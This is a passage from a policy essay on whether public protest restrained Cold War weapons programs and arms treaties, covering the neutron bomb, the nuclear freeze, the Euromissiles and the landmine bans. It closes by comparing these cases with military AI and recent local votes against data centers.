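Reagan might have dropped the shelters even if no one had protested, because he had called them technically doubtful and far too expensive during the 1980 campaign. Time's *Wanted* reported that two hawkish Republican senators had also turned against the plan. Reagan already favored the decision, and the opposition probably made it easier to take and harder to reverse. The opposition may also have made the world slightly less safe. A Soviet first strike could destroy missiles in fixed silos more easily than missiles hidden among thousands of shelters, so in a crisis an American president would have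 had more reason to launch the silo missiles early.

### The neutron bomb

The neutron bomb was a small hydrogen warhead for artillery shells and short-range missiles. It released more of its energy as radiation and less as blast, so NATO could kill the crews of advancing Soviet tanks while destroying less of West Germany. Hardly anyone noticed when Congress debated the idea openly in the early 1960s and heard public testimony about it in early 1977.

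On June 6, 1977, the reporter Walter Pincus described the neutron bomb in The Washington Post as a "killer warhead" buried in a budget. People soon knew it as the bomb that killed people and left buildings standing. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Neutron Bomb* (2017) reports that Harold Brown, then the secretary of defense, later said the Army would have received the warheads without anyone noticing if Pincus had not written his articles. In August 1977 Americans still favored building the bomb by 44 to 37 percent. During 1978 opposition reached 47 percent, and large crowds protested in Western Europe.

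In April 1978 President Carter deferred production of the neutron bomb, but the United States went on building warheads that technicians could convert into neutron bombs by inserting an extra component. Ford writes that Carter also secretly ordered the components. In 1981 Reagan approved full production but kept the finished warheads in the United States, which spared European governments another fight with their voters. The warheads never went to Europe, and the United States dismantled the last of them in 2003.

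The Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev promised not to build neutron bombs either. Carter replied that this meant nothing, since no huge tank army threatened the Soviet Union. The Soviets kept deploying the SS-20, a nuclear missile that could reach all of Western Europe. The neutron bomb is therefore the clearest case in this section of a government holding back a weapon while its rival carried on with a comparable threat.

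van Dijk (2015), in *Prelude to the Euromissile Crisis*, used Dutch, German and American documents to study why NATO's plan for the weapon failed. The Dutch government's reluctance mattered, but van Dijk judges that widespread public aversion was more decisive. Other accounts emphasize Carter's moral discomfort, or a standoff in which Carter wanted the Europeans to accept the weapon before the United States built it and they wanted the United States to decide first. Neither explanation really competes with public opinion. European leaders hesitated largely because of their voters, and a Harvard Kennedy School case study links Carter's reluctance partly to the bomb's public image.

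Ford adds that Soviet intelligence agencies spent heavily on the campaign against the neutron bomb and counted it among their greatest successes. They may well have made the protests bigger. But they had tried to steer Western peace movements for decades with mixed results, so Soviet spending does not explain why this particular weapon caused such revulsion.

NATO could also manage without the neutron bomb, because it already had thousands of nuclear warheads in Europe. Carter's retreat infuriated Helmut Schmidt, the West German chancellor, who had used a great deal of his political influence to support the weapon. According to the oral history organization ADST, the fiasco strengthened the Carter administration's resolve to deploy longer-range missiles, which NATO agreed to do in 1979.

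### The freeze and the Euromissiles

The new weapons, later known as the Euromissiles, were 572 American cruise and Pershing II missiles meant to counter the SS-20. NATO said it would deploy them from 1983 unless talks with the Soviet Union made them unnecessary. Millions of people protested in the years that followed, according to The Nation, with the largest marches in 1981 and 1983.

In the United States, a movement formed around a proposal by Randall Forsberg, a defense researcher, that both superpowers stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Most of the public came to support this "nuclear freeze", and the Democratic Party put it in its presidential platform, according to Wittner's *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact*. In June 1982 perhaps a million people rallied for it in New York. That November voters in several states passed freeze resolutions, and the next year the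 House of Representatives endorsed a freeze.

Neither movement got what it asked for. The first Euromissiles arrived in November 1983, and Soviet negotiators walked out of the talks. The two governments never agreed to a freeze. But in 1987, Reagan and the new Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which eliminated the Euromissiles and the SS-20s. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846.

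Supporters of the protesters see the INF Treaty as the protesters' victory. In *The Surprising Effect of the Nuclear Freeze Movement*, Wittner says the first sign that the outcry was having an effect came in early 1981, when West European leaders pressed the new Reagan administration to resume talks. That November, Reagan proposed that the United States cancel its missiles if the Soviet Union scrapped the SS-20s. The treaty later followed the same basic plan. The Nation argues that activists lost the fight over deployment but helped shape the terms of the negotiations.

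Ford argues the opposite, that the treaty was possible because Reagan ignored the protesters. If they had stopped the Euromissiles, the United States would have had nothing to trade for the SS-20s. Ford also credits the easing of the Cold War under Gorbachev. The timing favors this view. NuclearBan.US's *Economic pressures and the INF Treaty*, although written by antinuclear campaigners, says that American nuclear policy did not change while the protests were at their height and that the American movement nearly disappeared after Reagan's reelection in 1984. It suggests that boycotts of weapons companies made the difference instead, but its main evidence is that the boycotts were growing at the right time.

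Knopf's narrower claim, that pressure from the freeze movement made the Reagan administration negotiate sooner, holds up better against this criticism. Reagan had wanted to finish a large buildup before starting new arms talks. Knopf (1998), in *Domestic Sources of Preferences for Arms Cooperation*, also finds a statistical link between antinuclear protest and American decisions to seek talks on strategic weapons across the Cold War. Some of that link may exist because frightening times produce both protest and diplomacy, and Ford complains that Knopf pays too little attention to such outside events. But the White House took the freeze seriously enough to set up a special group in 1982 to counter the movement's influence on public opinion (*The SDI a further challenge for the US anti nuclear movement*).

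Protest therefore probably helped bring Reagan into negotiations, but it probably had little influence on the terms Gorbachev accepted. Nobody can test Ford's stronger claim that the Soviets would never have given up the SS-20s without the American deployment. Gorbachev made large cuts to Soviet conventional forces soon afterward without an equal concession in return, so a different bargain on the missiles is at least conceivable.

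The INF Treaty lasted until 2019, when the United States withdrew after accusing Russia of building a missile that the treaty banned.

### Landmines and cluster munitions

The 1997 Mine Ban Treaty, which covers antipersonnel mines, and the 2008 convention on cluster munitions are the nearest precedents for what opponents of autonomous weapons want, because they prohibit production as well as use. A coalition of more than 1,000 organizations campaigned for the Mine Ban Treaty and publicized the farmers and children that mines maimed long after wars had ended. Civilians were still 85 percent of recorded mine casualties in 2023, according to an article on ReliefWeb.

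The political scientist Richard Price argued in 1998 that campaigners changed what governments considered acceptable by connecting landmines to rules that governments already recognized, such as the duty to distinguish soldiers from civilians. He thought this made governments justify keeping a weapon that few had thought about. Knopf also thinks the two campaigns worked mainly through moral argument.

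Another explanation is that the treaties' members gave up little. The Cold War was over, and few of them expected to defend a long border against invasion. The United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan, which had more use for mines, never joined. The two explanations are compatible, since states are easier to persuade on moral grounds when they do not need the weapon. They lead to different predictions, however, because members bound by a taboo would keep complying if the weapon became useful again, while those that joined out of convenience would not.

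After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, five democracies that border Russia decided to leave the Mine Ban Treaty, each with its parliament's approval. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania notified the United Nations in June 2025 (Human Rights Watch, *Five European States Withdraw from Mine Ban Treaty*, 2025), and Finland and Poland soon did the same. Abramson's *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (2026) calls this the largest number of exits from any humanitarian disarmament treaty. Lithuania had already left the cluster munitions convention in March 2025.

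Finland's Ministry for Foreign Affairs' *Finland’s withdrawal from Ottawa Convention to take effect* attributes the withdrawal to the country's defense needs after Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Reuters' *Finland notifies UN of withdrawal from landmine ban treaty* (2025) reports that Finland and Lithuania also planned to start producing mines. An appeal from 101 Nobel laureates in defense of the treaty did not change either government's decision.

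The ReliefWeb article suggests that the five governments left the mine ban treaty mainly to show that they would do anything to defend themselves, and that mines would add little to their defenses. If so, campaigners have more reason to worry, because fear of a rival was enough to make governments abandon the ban even though the weapon offered little advantage. But the governments that left were those closest to the threat, and about 160 countries have so far stayed in the treaty.

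### What governments gave up

The table sorts the cases by the stage at which governments held back. Testing counts as part of research, and siting means choosing where to base a weapon.

| Case | Stage restrained | What continued | What the rival did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test ban, 1963 | Research (tests in the air, in space and underwater) | Underground tests, production and deployment | Accepted the same limits |
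| Sentinel, 1969 | Siting near cities, then deployment under the 1972 treaty | Development and a small deployment | Kept its Moscow system and accepted the 1972 treaty |
| Neutron bomb, 1978 | Production for three years, and deployment in Europe | Development, and storage in the United States | Kept deploying SS-20s |
| MX shelters, 1981 | Siting | Production, and deployment in silos | Kept its heavy missiles |
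| Nuclear freeze, early 1980s | None, though talks may have started sooner | Research, production and deployment | Carried on as well |
| Euromissiles, 1983–87 | Deployment, but only after the 1987 treaty | Most other nuclear programs | Scrapped its SS-20s |
| Landmines and cluster munitions | Production, deployment and use, by treaty members | Programs in the major military powers | Russia never joined |

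The test ban comes closest to meeting all five premises of the argument that citizens can slow an arms race. A large majority objected for years to something it could see, elected leaders responded, and the main rival accepted the same limits. Yet both countries kept designing and building new nuclear weapons.

The nuclear freeze proposal was aimed at the arms race itself, since it would have stopped testing, production and deployment together. It failed despite majority support in polls and at the ballot box. Leaders could respond to public pressure by agreeing to talks while they kept building weapons. In the other American cases, the public usually had a narrower complaint, which the government could satisfy without giving up much.

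### Which conditions went with success

People mobilized most readily when a weapon threatened them at home, as fallout, Sentinel and the MX shelters did. But visible local danger did not ensure that their opposition succeeded. Europeans who lived near the Euromissile bases knew they might become targets and marched in enormous numbers, but NATO deployed the missiles anyway. Governments also tend to answer local danger with local remedies. Once the Army moved Sentinel out of the suburbs, residents there had much less reason to care about missile defense.

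Reciprocal deals made restraint last longer, but they were not essential. The Soviet Union gave up nothing in return when the United States dropped the MX shelters, and it kept deploying SS-20s after Carter deferred the neutron bomb. The test ban and the INF Treaty did need Soviet agreement, and both limited weapons or tests that the United States would probably not have given up for long on its own.

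The most consistent condition for success was that states gave up little military capability. The United States could still test nuclear weapons underground, put the MX missile in silos and rely on the nuclear warheads that NATO already had. Most members of the Mine Ban Treaty did not expect to need mines. When leaders considered a program essential, as NATO's leaders did with the Euromissiles, they continued it despite years of protest.

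This pattern could partly be an illusion, because a government that abandons a weapon has good reason to say afterward that the weapon was unnecessary. The availability of substitutes is better evidence than such statements, and in the American cases the substitutes existed or were technically possible before the decision. The pattern also rests on only seven cases, all well known because the protests were large. A full count would include the programs that leaders quietly avoided and the many that went ahead without protest.

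### How military AI compares

Autonomous weapons, like the neutron bomb, have a terrible public image. The neutron bomb's designers considered it more precise and less destructive than the weapons it would replace, and many people found it more repulsive for that reason. A government that advertises autonomous drones as more accurate could provoke the same reaction. A single newspaper story by Pincus set off the opposition in 1977, so the public's present lack of interest in military AI could end quickly. However, Pincus found a named weapon in a public budget, and a change to a drone's software would be harder for a reporter to find.

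The comparison is less encouraging for opponents on military value. Hegseth's call for "military AI dominance" shows that American leaders see AI as central to future wars, which makes it more like the Euromissiles than the MX shelters. They might still accept a limit that left a good substitute. A rule that a person must approve every strike could, like underground testing, answer the public's strongest objection while letting the armed forces keep nearly everything else. It would then have the same weakness, because engineers could keep improving the targeting software and many citizens might lose interest once they heard that a person was in charge. Drones that need a person's approval to strike would also fail where an enemy jams their radio link.

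A reciprocal deal would be harder to reach than in 1963 or 1987. The superpowers could detect a nuclear explosion in the atmosphere from far away, and under the INF Treaty inspectors could watch workers destroy missiles. An outsider who sees a drone attack may be unable to tell whether a person approved it. Underground tests were similarly hard to verify in the 1960s, so the negotiators of 1963 left them out of the treaty. Diplomats at the CCW could similarly limit only what other countries can observe, but this might leave out the software that makes a weapon autonomous.

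Military AI differs from these weapons programs mainly in that it does no visible harm where engineers develop it. Developing a targeting program leaves no strontium in milk and requires no missile field beside a suburb. The visible part of the AI industry is the data center, and voters have turned against it. In November 2026, voters in 10 states considered 41 local measures to restrict data center construction and sided against the industry in nearly all of them, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026).

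These votes concerned utility bills, water and air, not weapons. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) mentions electricity costs, land use and local control. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) describes anger over utility costs and pollution. The results are good evidence that Americans will act against AI when it affects their own town and they can vote on it directly.

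Local votes against data centers could slow military AI slightly by making computing power scarcer or more expensive. But companies can build in another county, much as the Army moved its missiles from the suburbs to North Dakota, and the armed forces could pay more than most customers for the computing they need. A town that rejects a data center also can't control what the military runs on computers elsewhere.
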